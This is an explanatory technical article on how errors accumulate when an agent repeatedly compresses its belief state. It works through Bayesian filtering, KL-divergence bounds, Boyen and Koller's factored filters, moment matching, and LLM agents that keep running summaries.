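# How errors build up when an agent repeatedly compresses its beliefs

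## Belief states, updates and what a compression step discards

An agent that can see only part of its world needs a record of what it has learned. A robot tracks its position from unreliable sensors, and a language-model agent tracks the state of a task from the messages and files it has read. Over a long run the full record grows without limit, so the agent repeatedly replaces it with a smaller one and continues from that. Each replacement can lose information, and the next one starts from the already reduced record. Engineers have long asked whether such losses accumulate or fade, and the same question now applies to language-model agents that summarise their own history.

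### Beliefs and the two-part update

The *hidden state* is whatever is true of the world at a given moment that the agent can't observe directly. An *observation* is evidence that depends on the hidden state, often unreliably. A *belief state* is the probability distribution over the hidden state given everything observed so far. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) explains that a correctly computed belief state is a "sufficient statistic", meaning that once the agent has it, further detail about the past would add no information about the present state. In that sense, the exact belief is already a lossless compression of the history.

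Keeping only the most probable state would take less computation, but it is not enough. In an example from the same paper, the third square in a corridor of four is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes in the opposite direction. Suppose the agent starts with equal belief in the three ordinary squares, moves east and does not see the goal. It should now put probability 0.45 on the square just west of the goal, 0.45 on the square just east of it, and 0.10 on the far western one. An agent that kept only a single best guess would have to choose between the two squares next to the goal, and about half the time it would then move away from the goal.

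The exact update has two parts. The agent first *predicts*, by pushing the old belief through a model of how the state changes. It then *conditions*, by multiplying each state's probability by the chance that this state would have produced the new observation, and rescaling so that the total is one. In symbols, with s for the old state, s′ for the new one and o for the observation:

new belief(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s) × old belief(s)

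Suppose a road is either congested or clear. Between sensor readings, it stays in the same state with probability 0.8 and switches with probability 0.2. The sensor reports "slow" with probability 0.9 if the road is congested and 0.3 if it is clear. The agent starts with a 0.5 probability of congestion, and prediction leaves that unchanged. A "slow" report gives congestion a weight of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and a clear road a weight of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25. Before the next reading, prediction moves the probability of congestion back towards 0.5, to 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. A second "slow" report then raises it to about 0.85.

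### Why the exact belief gets out of hand

With two states, the belief is a single number. Thirty yes-or-no variables have about a billion joint settings, and the exact belief needs a probability for each. Thirty numbers would be enough if the variables were independent, but variables rarely stay independent. *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller 2013, originally from 1998) gives an example of a small network whose variables start out independent and have only a few links between them. By the third time step, no independence is left. If the agent also observes a sensor reading, this takes only two steps. It happens because when one variable influences two others, uncertainty about the first carries over to both. Evidence about either of them is then also evidence about the other and, a step later, about whatever they influence.

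For continuous quantities, the difficulty is that the exact belief can take more numbers to describe at each step. In some systems it stays a Gaussian (a bell curve) indefinitely, which needs only a mean and a variance. But if a vehicle may either brake or keep going at each step, one Gaussian becomes two, then four, and after twenty steps the exact belief is a mixture of more than a million. Boyen and Koller note that the number of components grows exponentially with time in most systems that combine discrete and continuous variables.

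### The loop and its two errors

Their remedy is a loop in which the agent first updates its belief on the new observation. The updated belief usually falls outside the family of representations that the agent can handle, so the agent replaces it with a nearby member of that family and starts the next update from there. This replacement is the *compression step*. An agent tracking cars on a freeway, for example, might compute its belief about each car separately and then treat the cars as independent. Other versions of the loop keep a single Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the updated belief (moment matching), a set of samples, or a paragraph of text.

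Measuring the damage takes some notion of distance between beliefs. The usual one is the *KL divergence*, which measures how badly a distribution q stands in for the true distribution p:

D(p‖q) = Σₛ p(s) ln [p(s) / q(s)]

The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when p and q are equal, and infinite if q rules out a state that p still allows. It is not symmetric. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, a test of how well language models update their beliefs, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) use the exact belief as p because this order penalises a model for discarding a hypothesis that is still possible. They consider that a bigger problem in scientific work than being slow to drop a hypothesis that has been ruled out.

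KL divergence suits the loop because prediction never increases it, and conditioning never increases it on average over the observations that might arrive, though a particular observation can. Suppose that, just before a reading, the exact belief puts 0.95 on congestion and the agent's belief puts 0.99. The divergence is 0.041 nats. An unexpected "fast" report raises it to 0.199, while the much more likely "slow" report lowers it to 0.014. Weighted by the probability of each report, the average is 0.038.

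Suppose the road agent now keeps only one word between readings, either "congested", "unsure" or "clear". When it reads the word back, it takes the probability of congestion to be 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1, respectively.

| Stage | Exact belief | Agent's belief | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first "slow" report | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0 |
| After compression to "congested" | 0.750 | 0.900 | 0.092 |
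| After prediction | 0.650 | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| After the second "slow" report | 0.848 | 0.895 | 0.011 |
| After the second compression | 0.848 | 0.900 | 0.013 |

The *local error* is the distortion that one compression step adds. The first step adds 0.092 nats and the second adds less than 0.003. The *inherited error* is the distortion carried into a step from all earlier ones, and it makes up about four fifths of the final 0.013 nats. Most of the original error has faded by then, largely because the road may have changed in the meantime, and that possibility pulled both beliefs towards the middle. In general, how quickly old errors fade depends on the mixing rate, which is the smallest share of probability on which any two starting states must agree after one transition.

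Boyen and Koller define local error in the same way, as the distance a compression step adds between the agent's belief and the exact one. This error can be negative, because compression can happen to move an inaccurate belief closer to the exact one. The definition is hard to apply because the exact belief is normally unknown, so they also give a stricter test that compares only the agent's beliefs just before and just after compression.

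### What later evidence can repair

The *data-processing inequality* sets a limit on all such schemes. It concerns mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing that comes from knowing another. Suppose X influences Y, and someone computes Z from Y alone. Then Z cannot carry more information about X than Y does. Xie, in *Lecture 4*, of a course on information theory, puts it this way: "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference." The proof is one line of bookkeeping. The information that Y and Z jointly carry about X splits in two ways:

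I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

The last term is zero because Z depends on X only through Y, and the other terms cannot be negative. So I(X;Y) is at least as large as I(X;Z).

A compression step need not lose anything that matters. For example, the number of heads in a hundred coin tosses is as useful for estimating the coin's bias as the full sequence. But if a step does discard relevant information, later processing of the compressed version cannot recover it, so the agent needs a new observation or a stored copy of the original.

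In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) apply this to a *running summary*, a text that a language model rewrites at each step using only the previous summary and the newest observations. They measure loss as the expected KL divergence between an ideal reader's belief about the target given the full history and the same reader's belief given only the summary. This loss is exactly the sum of what the latest rewrite dropped from its input and what the earlier history could still have added to that input. If each rewrite loses at most ε, the total loss after t rewrites is at most tε. The actual loss may be far lower, and it can be zero throughout if the summary has room to encode the exact belief.

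The ceiling rises with t partly because the result also has to cover *static targets*, facts that do not change while the agent works, such as a user's instruction or a value in a document. Prediction does not reduce the error for a static target. Suppose the road in the example stays in one condition all day. After the first "slow" report, the exact odds of congestion are 3 to 1, but the agent, having stored "congested", reads back 9 to 1. A second "slow" report triples both, making the exact odds 9 to 1 and the agent's odds 27 to 1. Without further compression, the agent's odds stay three times too high however many readings follow. The divergence after the second report is 0.041 nats, compared with 0.011 when the road could change.

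Further readings still help, in a different way. As evidence accumulates, both beliefs approach the truth, and a threefold error hardly matters when the odds are thousands to one. But this repair requires more observations that bear on the same fact. An agent can get these from a sensor, but not from a user who gives an instruction only once, at the start.

Later observations cannot repair every compression error, even when they are relevant. If compression reduces a possibility's probability to exactly zero, evidence cannot raise it again, because conditioning only multiplies the existing probability. If the state can change, however, prediction may move probability back. Lost connections between facts are harder to notice. Suppose an agent knows that exactly one of two bridges is closed, but stores this as a separate 50 per cent chance of closure for each. When it later finds the first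 bridge open, it should conclude that the second is closed, but its compressed belief still gives that a 50 per cent chance.

### How a written summary fits the loop

Language models can read only a limited amount of text at once, and long inputs are costly, so agents built on them often keep a running summary. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) follows the classical scheme closely. At each step the model receives the task instructions, its previous belief, its last action and the resulting observation, and writes a new belief. In a separate call, the model then chooses the next action from the new belief, without the history. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Liu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same structure as a chain from state to history to summary, which is the form the data-processing inequality requires.

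The inequality gives a reason to worry about details that appear only once. In the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) calls the gradual loss of rare details over successive compressions "summarization drift". In Du's example, an instruction from the first day of work never to call the production database directly survives one summary but is gone by the third. This is an illustration, not a measurement, but it fits the unrepairable case because the target is static and nobody repeats the instruction. Du advises also keeping the raw records in an external store, so the agent can return to the original.

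The comparison to a filter is loose in two respects. First, a summary is text rather than a probability distribution. "The user probably wants the cheaper option" assigns no number, and its meaning depends on the model that reads it. Second, the text doesn't capture everything the model has inferred. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple linear predictors to recover hidden facts about a game, such as an opponent's card, from the internal activations of three open-weight models. In four of five comparisons, these predictors were more accurate than the models' own answers to direct questions. This shows that the information was present in a recoverable form, but it doesn't show that the models were using it.

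A model's stated probabilities can also be inconsistent with each other. When Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of logically related events in separate conversations, the answers broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in thirty for Gemma 4 31B. An agent that restarts from a summary is probably closer to the separate-conversation case, because it can see only the earlier answers that the summary preserved.

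The other difference is in the update. In Boyen and Koller's scheme, the update is exact and only the compression introduces error. A language model usually updates and compresses its beliefs in a single piece of writing, and it can get either step wrong. Lidayan and colleagues found two main causes of error in written beliefs: faulty reasoning about a new observation, such as assuming that a secret code cannot repeat a character, and false memories of events that never happened. Models often corrected themselves when a later observation contradicted the belief, but by then they had used turns that they might not get back. The data-processing inequality does not rule out false memories, because it limits how much information a summary can carry about the past but not how much plausible detail a model can invent.

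The size of the update error depends heavily on the model and its tools. In the tests by Filbry and colleagues, models without a reasoning mode departed substantially from Bayes' rule after a few observations. With reasoning switched on, models came close to the exact answer on problems with a closed-form solution, and when they could also run code, they did so on problems without one. But in the closed-form and code-execution tests, the model saw every earlier experiment and result each time, so those tests provide little evidence about what happens when it must start from its own previous summary.

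In open-ended work there is also no exact belief to compare with, because nobody can write down the true state of the task. As a proxy, Liu and colleagues ask the model, given only its current summary, how far the task has progressed and what information is still missing, then measure how uncertain the model is about each word of its answer. Larger falls in this uncertainty went with higher accuracy on long question-answering tasks (an absolute correlation of about 0.68). But the proxy measures how clear the summary is, not whether it is true, so a summary that confidently states the wrong value could score as well as one that states the right value.

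## Independent factors on a freeway and a water plant

In the road example, most of the first compression error soon faded because the road might have changed. Boyen and Koller proved that old errors fade this way whenever the hidden state changes randomly enough from one step to the next, and that the total error from repeated compression then stays below a fixed limit on average. They tested this on models of a freeway and a water purification plant, replacing one exact belief about many variables with separate beliefs about small groups of them.

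### How randomness brings two beliefs together

Take two copies of a process that start in different states. After one transition, each copy has some probability of being in each possible new state. For every new state, take the smaller of the two probabilities, then add these up. The total is the share of probability on which the two copies must now agree. The *mixing rate* γ is the smallest such total over all pairs of starting states i and k:

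γ = min over i, k of Σⱼ min[P(j | i), P(j | k)]

A switch that flips with probability 0.05 at each step has γ = 0.1. If it starts on, it is on at the next step with probability 0.95 and off with probability 0.05. If it starts off, these probabilities swap. The two distributions overlap by 0.05 on "on" and 0.05 on "off", and γ is the sum. The road switches with probability 0.2, so its γ is 0.4. γ ranges from 0 for a process that never changes to 1 for a process that draws each new state independently of the current one.

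The *contraction theorem* states that one transition multiplies the KL divergence between any two beliefs by at most 1 − γ. Mathematicians already knew that a transition never increases the divergence, and that for many processes it eventually falls to zero. But compression adds new error at every step, so bounding the accumulated error requires a guaranteed rate of shrinkage. Such a rate was known for Euclidean distance, but conditioning on an observation can increase that distance by an arbitrarily large factor.

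The proof splits each transition into two stages. For the switch, flipping with probability 0.05 is equivalent to forgetting the old position with probability 0.1 and choosing the new one by a fair coin toss, and otherwise leaving the switch alone. Half of the coin tosses give the old position again, so the chance of a flip is 0.05.

In the first stage, the process either enters a special "forgotten" state or keeps its old state. After this stage, the exact belief and the agent's belief both give the forgotten state a probability of 0.1, so it contributes nothing to the divergence between them. Every other probability is multiplied by 0.9 in both beliefs, which leaves their ratios unchanged, so the divergence is exactly 0.9 times what it was. The second stage picks the new state through an ordinary random transition, which cannot increase the divergence.

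Boyen and Koller show that a similar split exists for every process and every pair of beliefs, with γ as the probability of forgetting. The resulting factor is a worst-case bound. In the road example, prediction cut the divergence from 0.092 to 0.020 nats, while the theorem guaranteed only a fall to 0.055.

### Where the errors level off

Suppose each compression step adds at most ε to the divergence. The newest error counts in full, the one before it has shrunk by a factor of 1 − γ, the one before that by (1 − γ)², and so on. The total is a geometric series:

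ε + (1 − γ)ε + (1 − γ)²ε + … ≤ ε/γ

This sum remains valid when the agent conditions on observations, because conditioning never increases KL divergence on average. For the switch, with ε = 0.01, the upper bound is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 nats.

| Compression steps so far | Limit on error if γ = 0.1 (nats) | Limit on error if γ = 0 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 0.50 |
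| 1,000 | 0.100 | 10.00 |

With γ = 0.1, the limit on any one error's contribution halves about every seven steps, so only the last few dozen compressions matter. Still, an error of 0.1 nats is not negligible, since it is about the gap between an exact belief of 0.50 and an agent's belief of 0.71. The ceiling is ten times the local error, so it is reassuring only if the local error is small.

The theorem also covers agents that act. The proof handles one transition at a time, so the transition can depend on the agent's action, as long as it is random enough under every action.

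### Why many variables need a factored belief

In a panel of N independent switches that each flip with probability δ, each switch alone has a mixing rate of 2δ. The mixing rate of the whole panel is at most (4δ)^(N/2), which shrinks exponentially as switches are added. This is surprising because the switches don't interact, so one would expect the panel to forget as fast as a single switch.

The reason is clear from comparing a panel with every switch on and one with every switch off. For any new pattern, the two probabilities of reaching it multiply to [δ(1 − δ)]^N, so the smaller is at most the square root of that product. There are 2^N patterns, so the total agreement is at most [4δ(1 − δ)]^(N/2). For ten switches with δ = 0.05, this makes γ less than 0.00032, and with ε = 0.01 the ceiling is more than 31 nats. By comparison, an agent that ignored all evidence and gave every pattern equal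 probability would never be more than 6.9 nats from the exact belief.

Some errors last that long, so a better definition of γ would not help. Suppose every switch is off, and the agent divides its belief between "all off" and "all on". One step spreads each possibility slightly over similar states, but the two resulting distributions hardly overlap, so the mistaken part of the belief remains almost intact.

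The problem comes from the agent's false belief that the switches must all be in the same position. Boyen and Koller fix this with a *factored belief*, which stores a separate distribution for each group of variables and treats the groups as independent. If the agent's belief about the panel is factored, the divergence shrinks at the rate of a single switch, 2δ. This holds whatever connections between switches the exact belief contains, which helps because the agent can control only the form of its own belief.

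In most real systems the groups do interact. Suppose each group depends on at most r groups and influences at most q, counting itself in both cases, and each has a mixing rate of at least γ. The rate for the whole system is then at least

γ* = (γ/r)^q

The two kinds of connection weaken the bound by very different amounts. When a group depends on several others, the proof counts the loss of any one input as forgetting, so it has to divide γ among the r inputs. If a group influences several others, its old state survives until it has been lost along every route. The proof treats these q routes as independent, so it multiplies q small probabilities together. With γ = 0.1 and r = q = 2, γ* is 0.0025, and the ceiling for ε = 0.01 rises from 0.1 to 4 nats. Raising q to 3 increases the ceiling to 80 nats.

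Others have since reused this analysis. *Exploiting Causality for Selective Belief Filtering in Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2014) applies the formula to another factored filter, and *Factored Filtering of Continuous-Time Systems* (2012) adapts the contraction argument to systems that change in continuous time.

### The freeway and water-plant experiments

The freeway model, BAT, has ten variables in its belief state, which fall into two weakly interacting groups of five. The other model, WATER, describes the biological processes in a purification plant and has eight variables in its belief state. Both are small enough that Boyen and Koller could compute the exact belief at every step and compare it with the factored one. They generated the observations from the models, so the agent's model was correct and factoring was the only source of error. WATER had no sensors, so they added noisy copies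 of a few state variables as sensors.

On a typical BAT run of 1,000 steps, the factored belief with two groups of five had an average error of 0.0007 nats. The error occasionally spiked, reaching 0.065 at most, but showed no upward trend. Each step took 0.11 seconds, compared with 1.72 for the exact belief, a 15-fold speedup.

For WATER, they used three groups of variables and ran the model for 3,000 steps. The error averaged 0.006 nats and stayed below 0.06 except for one spike to 0.14, and the calculation was 31 times faster than the exact one. They then let the groups overlap, assuming they were independent only given the values of the shared variables. On the same observations, this reduced the average error to 0.0015 nats and the peak to 0.018, and was still 13 times faster than exact calculation.

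Boyen and Koller also compared three ways of dividing the BAT variables, averaging the error over eight runs.

| Group sizes | Mixing rate of slowest group | r | q | γ* | Average error (nats) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 5 | 0.00040 | 2 | 2 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0006 | 15× |
| 3 + 2 + 4 + 1 | 0.00077 | 3 | 2 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.015 | 20× |
| 3 + 3 + 4 | 0.0022 | 3 | 3 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.13 | 20× |

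With these values of γ*, the theorem correctly predicts that the error stays bounded, but the bound is too loose to show how large the error will be. Even if each compression added only a millionth of a nat, the bound for the first division would be 25 nats, about 40,000 times the measured error.

The formula does better as a rough guide to choosing groups. It gives by far the lowest rate to the 3 + 3 + 4 division, which Boyen and Koller chose without regard to the network's structure, and that division did worst. The slowest group in that division mixes faster than the slowest group in either of the other two divisions, but the extra outgoing connection lowers the rate by more than the faster mixing raises it.

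However, the formula did not predict the whole ranking. It puts the four-group division slightly ahead of 5 + 5, but the four-group division's measured error was 25 times larger. This is likely because smaller groups cut more connections at each compression, which increases the local error. Boyen and Koller had predicted this difference, but only by judgement, because they had no formula for ε. The comparison also falls slightly outside the theory, because the two finer divisions separate variables that influence each other within a single time step, which the theorem does not allow.

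Observations helped more than the theorem guarantees. When Boyen and Koller removed them, the error settled at a constant level. With observations, the error fluctuated much more, but its average was typically much lower, especially for the better divisions. The proof uses only the fact that observations don't increase the error on average, which is probably one reason the ceiling is so far above the measured errors.

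### When the guarantee fails

The ceiling applies to the average error over all the observation sequences the process might produce. In a particular run, an improbable reading can push the error well above the ceiling. Later transitions shrink even a large error at the usual guaranteed rate, but with a γ* of 10⁻⁸ that rate is too slow to help.

A more basic difficulty is that the agent normally can't calculate ε, because it doesn't have the exact belief. Boyen and Koller's stricter test instead takes the largest value, over all states, of

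ln(probability before compression / probability after compression)

If this never exceeds ε, the theorem applies. The test can be very conservative. In the road example, the first compression reduced the probability of a clear road from 0.25 to 0.10, so the test gives ln 2.5 = 0.92, about ten times the actual local error of 0.092.

If γ = 0, there is no ceiling. This happens when the target is static, or when a larger system contains even one static variable, because two states that differ in that variable can never become the same, however much everything else changes. An agent that tracks moving traffic together with one fixed instruction therefore has no guarantee for its belief as a whole. It may still have a guarantee for the traffic alone, if the instruction affects neither the traffic nor the readings.

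Some changing processes also have γ = 0. In the corridor of four squares, a robot at the west end and one at the east end cannot reach the same square in a single move. They can after several moves, but the theorem cannot always be applied to blocks of moves instead, because observations that arrive within a block can prevent forgetting. Mehta (2026), in *Duality Theory for Filter Stability in Hidden Markov Models*, cites a counterexample by Kaijser in which the hidden state forgets where it started but the belief need not.

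A simple case of this kind is a token on a ring of four squares, numbered 1 to 4. At each step it either stays put or moves one square clockwise, with equal probability. Without observations, every belief about its position drifts towards a probability of one quarter for each square. With a perfect sensor that reports whether the square's number is odd or even, the agent can tell whether the token has just moved, but not whether it began on square 1 or square 3, so any uncertainty between those two starting squares never changes. If the exact belief gives each of them a probability of 0.5 and the agent gives square 1 a probability of 0.9, the agent's error never shrinks. Theorems for this setting exclude such cases with an extra condition on the sensor, which sensors with ordinary random noise satisfy.

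### When independence is a good approximation

The 1998 theory left people to estimate ε by intuition. In *Exploiting the Architecture of Dynamic Systems*, Boyen and Koller (1999) replaced it with a quantity the agent can calculate, the KL divergence from its belief just before compression to its belief just after. For two groups, this equals the mutual information between them, and for more groups it is a sum of such terms. They argued that this quantity should be close to the theorem's ε when the agent's belief is already accurate, but they had not yet proved it.

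They also used the mixing rate to measure how strongly one group influences another. If a neighbouring car's position makes almost no difference to what this car does next, the mixing rate from the neighbour to this car is close to one. For two groups with K joint states and a mixing rate of at least m in each direction, the mutual information created in one step is at most

3 × ln K × (1 − m)

This bound is loose too. For two cars with 100 joint states and m = 0.99, it allows 0.14 nats per step.

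Cars on a freeway also have common influences, such as the weather or overall traffic, so it may be better to treat them as independent given the traffic level, which is the same approach as the overlapping groups in WATER. The 1999 analysis shows that this works best when the shared variable changes slowly, because most of its recent history can then be inferred from its current value. But a slow variable also slows forgetting. The shared variable also joins all the cars into one large group when calculating γ*, and large groups tend to have low mixing rates. The WATER result suggests that the smaller local error can outweigh these drawbacks.

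Some interactions are strong but brief, as when one car cuts in front of another. Boyen and Koller propose keeping a joint belief about the two cars until the connection has faded, then splitting it into separate beliefs. If each car has a mixing rate of 0.1 under normal conditions, the upper bound on what remains of the original connection is multiplied by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 at each step. After 20 steps, the bound is about 1.5 per cent of its initial value, although weak interactions in the meantime add a little more. The analysis assumes that the agent can detect the strong interaction when it happens, for example from a car's indicator lights.

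Pfeffer (2012), in *Approximate Separability for Weak Interaction in Dynamic Systems*, considered both sets of bounds too weak to reflect how well the method works in practice. He asked the narrower question of when factoring gives the right belief about each group, even if it gets the connections between groups wrong. One answer is *separability*. Suppose a stretch of road keeps its own condition with probability 0.7 and otherwise copies the condition of the next stretch. At each step, its new condition depends on one stretch or the other, never on both in combination. The agent can therefore predict it from a separate belief about each stretch, and ignoring the connection between them adds no error. The beliefs are no longer exact once the agent uses observations, because what a reading about one stretch implies for the other depends on that connection.

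Real systems are rarely fully separable, but many come close. Pfeffer proved that if a variable keeps its value with probability at least κ, whatever the other group does, it is separable to at least degree κ. The switch that flips with probability 0.05 is therefore at least 95 per cent separable. Slow change reduces the mixing rate but makes factoring more accurate, so it has opposite effects in the two theories. This may help explain why BAT's errors were so small even though some of its groups had mixing rates below 0.001.

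In Pfeffer's tests on 10,000 small random models, separable models had very small errors even with observations, and models that were only half separable also did well. Weak correlation does not explain the result, because the groups in the separable models were not especially independent. In a six-variable example, the obvious division into two groups of three gave an average error of 0.038 in the probability of one variable. Dividing the variables into three pairs, chosen for separability, reduced this to 0.018.

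For the special case of two yes-or-no variables with a sensor on one of them, Pfeffer also proved an upper bound close to the actual error. The bound on the error in the unobserved variable's probability averaged 0.00066, compared with a measured error of 0.00024. This shows that a guarantee can be informative when it uses the details of how variables interact, but the models are too small to show that equally tight bounds are possible for a model the size of BAT.

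### Ceilings that do not depend on mixing

Observations helped in the BAT experiments, which suggests a different source of stability. In *The Value of Observation for Monitoring Dynamic Systems*, Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour used the sensor alone to derive an upper bound on the error. An agent with a wrong belief tends to mispredict the next reading, which then corrects the belief. If the agent's model of the sensor is accurate, conditioning on the reading reduces the expected KL divergence between the correct belief and the agent's belief by exactly the KL divergence between the predictions of the reading based on each.

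In the previous section's example, the exact belief of 0.95 in congestion implies a 0.870 chance of a "slow" report, while the agent's belief of 0.99 implies a 0.894 chance. The divergence between these predictions is 0.003 nats, which equals the average drop in the divergence between the beliefs, from 0.041 to 0.038.

Even-Dar and colleagues define the *value of observation* as the smallest fraction of the difference between any two beliefs that carries over to the sensor readings they predict. A sensor that reports the true state with probability 0.8 and a random state otherwise has a value of 0.8, and a useless sensor has a value of zero. Their agent also mixes a small amount of the uniform distribution into its belief at each step. Otherwise, it could become so confident in a wrong state that new evidence would take very long to correct the belief.

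The resulting ceiling is proportional to the square root of the error added per step, divided by the value of observation. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, reducing the error per step a hundredfold therefore lowers the ceiling only tenfold, whereas ε/γ would fall a hundredfold. But the result doesn't require the hidden state to change, so it covers a static target that the sensor keeps reporting on. Engineers can also lower this ceiling by adding sensors, whereas they usually can't make the system more random.

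The main result concerns agents with a slightly wrong model of the world. Even-Dar and colleagues state that it extends to factored beliefs, but omit the proof for lack of space. The condition on the sensor is also demanding. In the four-square corridor, three squares look identical, so the value of observation is zero. Even-Dar and colleagues leave open what happens when observations are informative in most states but not all.

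*An Operator-Theoretic Analysis of Nonlinear Filtering under Model Misspecification* (González, Akyıldız and colleagues, 2026) combines the two sources of forgetting. It measures error by *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two beliefs give to any event, which is at most one. Suppose a wrong model of the dynamics adds at most ε per step, and prediction and conditioning together multiply the expected distance by at most C, where C is below one. Then the long-run average error is at most ε/(1 − C). This is the same geometric series as before, with 1 − C in place of γ. C can be below one even if prediction alone does not shrink the distance. However, the bound requires that conditioning does not increase total variation, which it can do even on average.

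Other recent results ask only that the exact filter be stable, meaning that exact updates bring any two starting beliefs together. Li, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Ensemble Controlled-Flow Filtering for Implicit Data Assimilation*, assume that n exact updates shrink the total variation between two beliefs to at most Kϱⁿ times its original value, where ϱ is below one. To see how this limits compression errors, imagine one agent that compresses only at the first step and updates exactly from then on, another that compresses at the first two steps, and so on. Each agent differs from the next by a single compression error, and that error passes only through exact updates on its way to the present. Adding up the differences gives a ceiling of

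largest local error × K/(1 − ϱ)

This avoids the need to know the exact belief. Total variation, unlike KL divergence, obeys the triangle inequality, so the distances between successive agents can be added to bound the total error. The local error is then the distance between the agent's belief before and after compression, which it can calculate in a small enough system. The hard part is showing that the exact filter is stable, and at what rate. With K = 1 and a local error of 0.01, a ϱ of 0.9 gives a ceiling of 0.1, but a ϱ of 0.99 gives a ceiling of 1, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1.

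Taghvaei and Mehta (2024), in *How to implement the Bayes' formula in the age of ML?*, use a similar assumption for a different approximate filter. They acknowledge that the usual method of verifying the assumption applies only to a restricted class of systems, such as those confined to a bounded region, and that nobody has fully characterised the systems that satisfy it. *On a class of constrained Bayesian filters and their numerical implementation* (2025) studies filters that restrict the belief to part of the state space. It obtains bounds that hold at all times even if forgetting is slower than exponential, and bounds that can change with time under a weaker assumption. *Scalable Bayesian Inference for Nonlinear Conservation Laws* (2026) bounds the accumulated error of a Gaussian filter, also by assuming a contraction.

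More is known about when the exact filter eventually recovers from a wrong starting belief. Mehta proves that it does under any one of three conditions, provided the starting belief rules out exactly the same states as the correct one. The first is that the hidden state's dependence on its past fades and the sensor has enough noise. The second is that the system is *observable*, meaning that the readings eventually distinguish any two starting beliefs. The third is that it is *detectable*, which roughly means that any difference the readings cannot reveal fades by itself. Eventual recovery from one error is a weaker guarantee than the uniform rate that Li and colleagues assume, so it doesn't by itself bound errors that recur at every step.

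A static target can meet the second condition if noisy readings of it keep arriving, but an instruction a user gives only once meets none of the three.

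## Many-peaked beliefs replaced by a single Gaussian

A belief about a position or a temperature covers a continuous range, so the agent cannot store a probability for every value. Engineers usually have it store a single Gaussian instead. The ε/γ ceiling rarely helps here, because two starting positions can be so far apart that their next positions hardly overlap, which makes γ zero. A Gaussian also has only one peak, but evidence often leaves several separate possibilities.

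### Finding the closest Gaussian

In *assumed-density filtering*, the agent processes observations one at a time. It updates its Gaussian belief exactly on each observation, but the result, p, usually isn't Gaussian. The agent then replaces p with the Gaussian q that minimizes the KL divergence D(p‖q).

Finding q takes no search. The divergence is a term that depends only on p, minus the average of ln q(x) under p. For a Gaussian with mean m and variance v, the part that depends on q is

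½ ln(2πv) + [variance of p + (mean of p − m)²] / (2v)

The squared term vanishes when m equals the mean of p. Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero then gives v equal to the variance of p. So the closest Gaussian has the same mean and variance as p, which is why the method is also called *moment matching*. Two beliefs with very different shapes therefore compress to the same Gaussian if they have the same mean and variance.

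This depends on the order of p and q. D(p‖q) is large when q gives little probability to states that are likely under p, so the Gaussian that minimises it is wide enough to cover every peak. With D(q‖p), the best Gaussian for two well-separated peaks would sit on one of them and give the other almost no probability.

Several fields arrived at the method independently. *Expectation Propagation for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Minka, 2013, originally 2001) traces the name to control engineering, where Maybeck described the method in 1982, and cites a 1992 statistical version by Lauritzen. Boyen and Koller's factored filter is another instance, because the closest belief with independent variables keeps each variable's own distribution. Opper and Winther used the idea for online learning, where a classifier updates its belief about its weights after each training example. *Expectation Propagation*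 (2014) works through such a classifier. The best weights are a static target because they don't change as examples arrive.

### One compression, two different outcomes

Suppose an object is near −3 or near +3 on a line, with equal probability and a variance of 1 around each point. Its position has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 + 3² = 10. The Gaussian with the same mean and variance is highest at 0, where its density is about 28 times the true density (0.126 against 0.0044). At −3 and +3, the Gaussian's density is only 40 per cent of the true density. The local error is 0.46 nats.

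Now a sensor measures the position directly, with a noise variance of 1, and reads 3. This makes the left-hand peak about 8,000 times less likely than the right-hand one, so the exact mean becomes 3.00. The agent's mean moves from 0 to 2.73, ten elevenths of the way to 3. Its variance is still too large, but one reading has corrected most of the error caused by the compression.

Suppose instead that the sensor measures the square of the position, again with a noise variance of 1, and reads 9. This reading fits positions of −3 and +3 equally well, so the exact belief narrows to two thin peaks near those values. The agent's updated belief also has two peaks, but compressing it again produces almost the same broad Gaussian as before.

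| Stage | Exact belief | Stored Gaussian | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first compression | Peaks at −3 and +3, variance 1 each | Mean 0, variance 10 | 0.46 |
| After reading x = 3 | Mean 3.00, variance 0.50 | Mean 2.73, variance 0.91 | 0.11 |
| After reading x² = 9 instead | Peaks near −3 and +3, variance 0.03 each | Mean 0, variance 8.9 | 2.2 |

The loss becomes apparent when the agent next learns that the position is positive. The exact belief becomes a single peak near 3 with a standard deviation of 0.16. The agent updates its stored Gaussian instead and gets a mean of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 1.8, so it has lost almost all of the information in the squared reading. As Minka puts it, "information that is discarded early on may turn out to be important later."

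Moment matching also discards skew and the true size of the tails. For example, if a waiting time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour, the matching Gaussian gives a 16 per cent probability to a negative wait. It also puts the probability of waiting more than five hours at 0.003 per cent, when the true figure is 0.67 per cent. An agent that used this Gaussian to plan for rare delays would greatly underestimate their probability, even though its mean and variance are exactly right.

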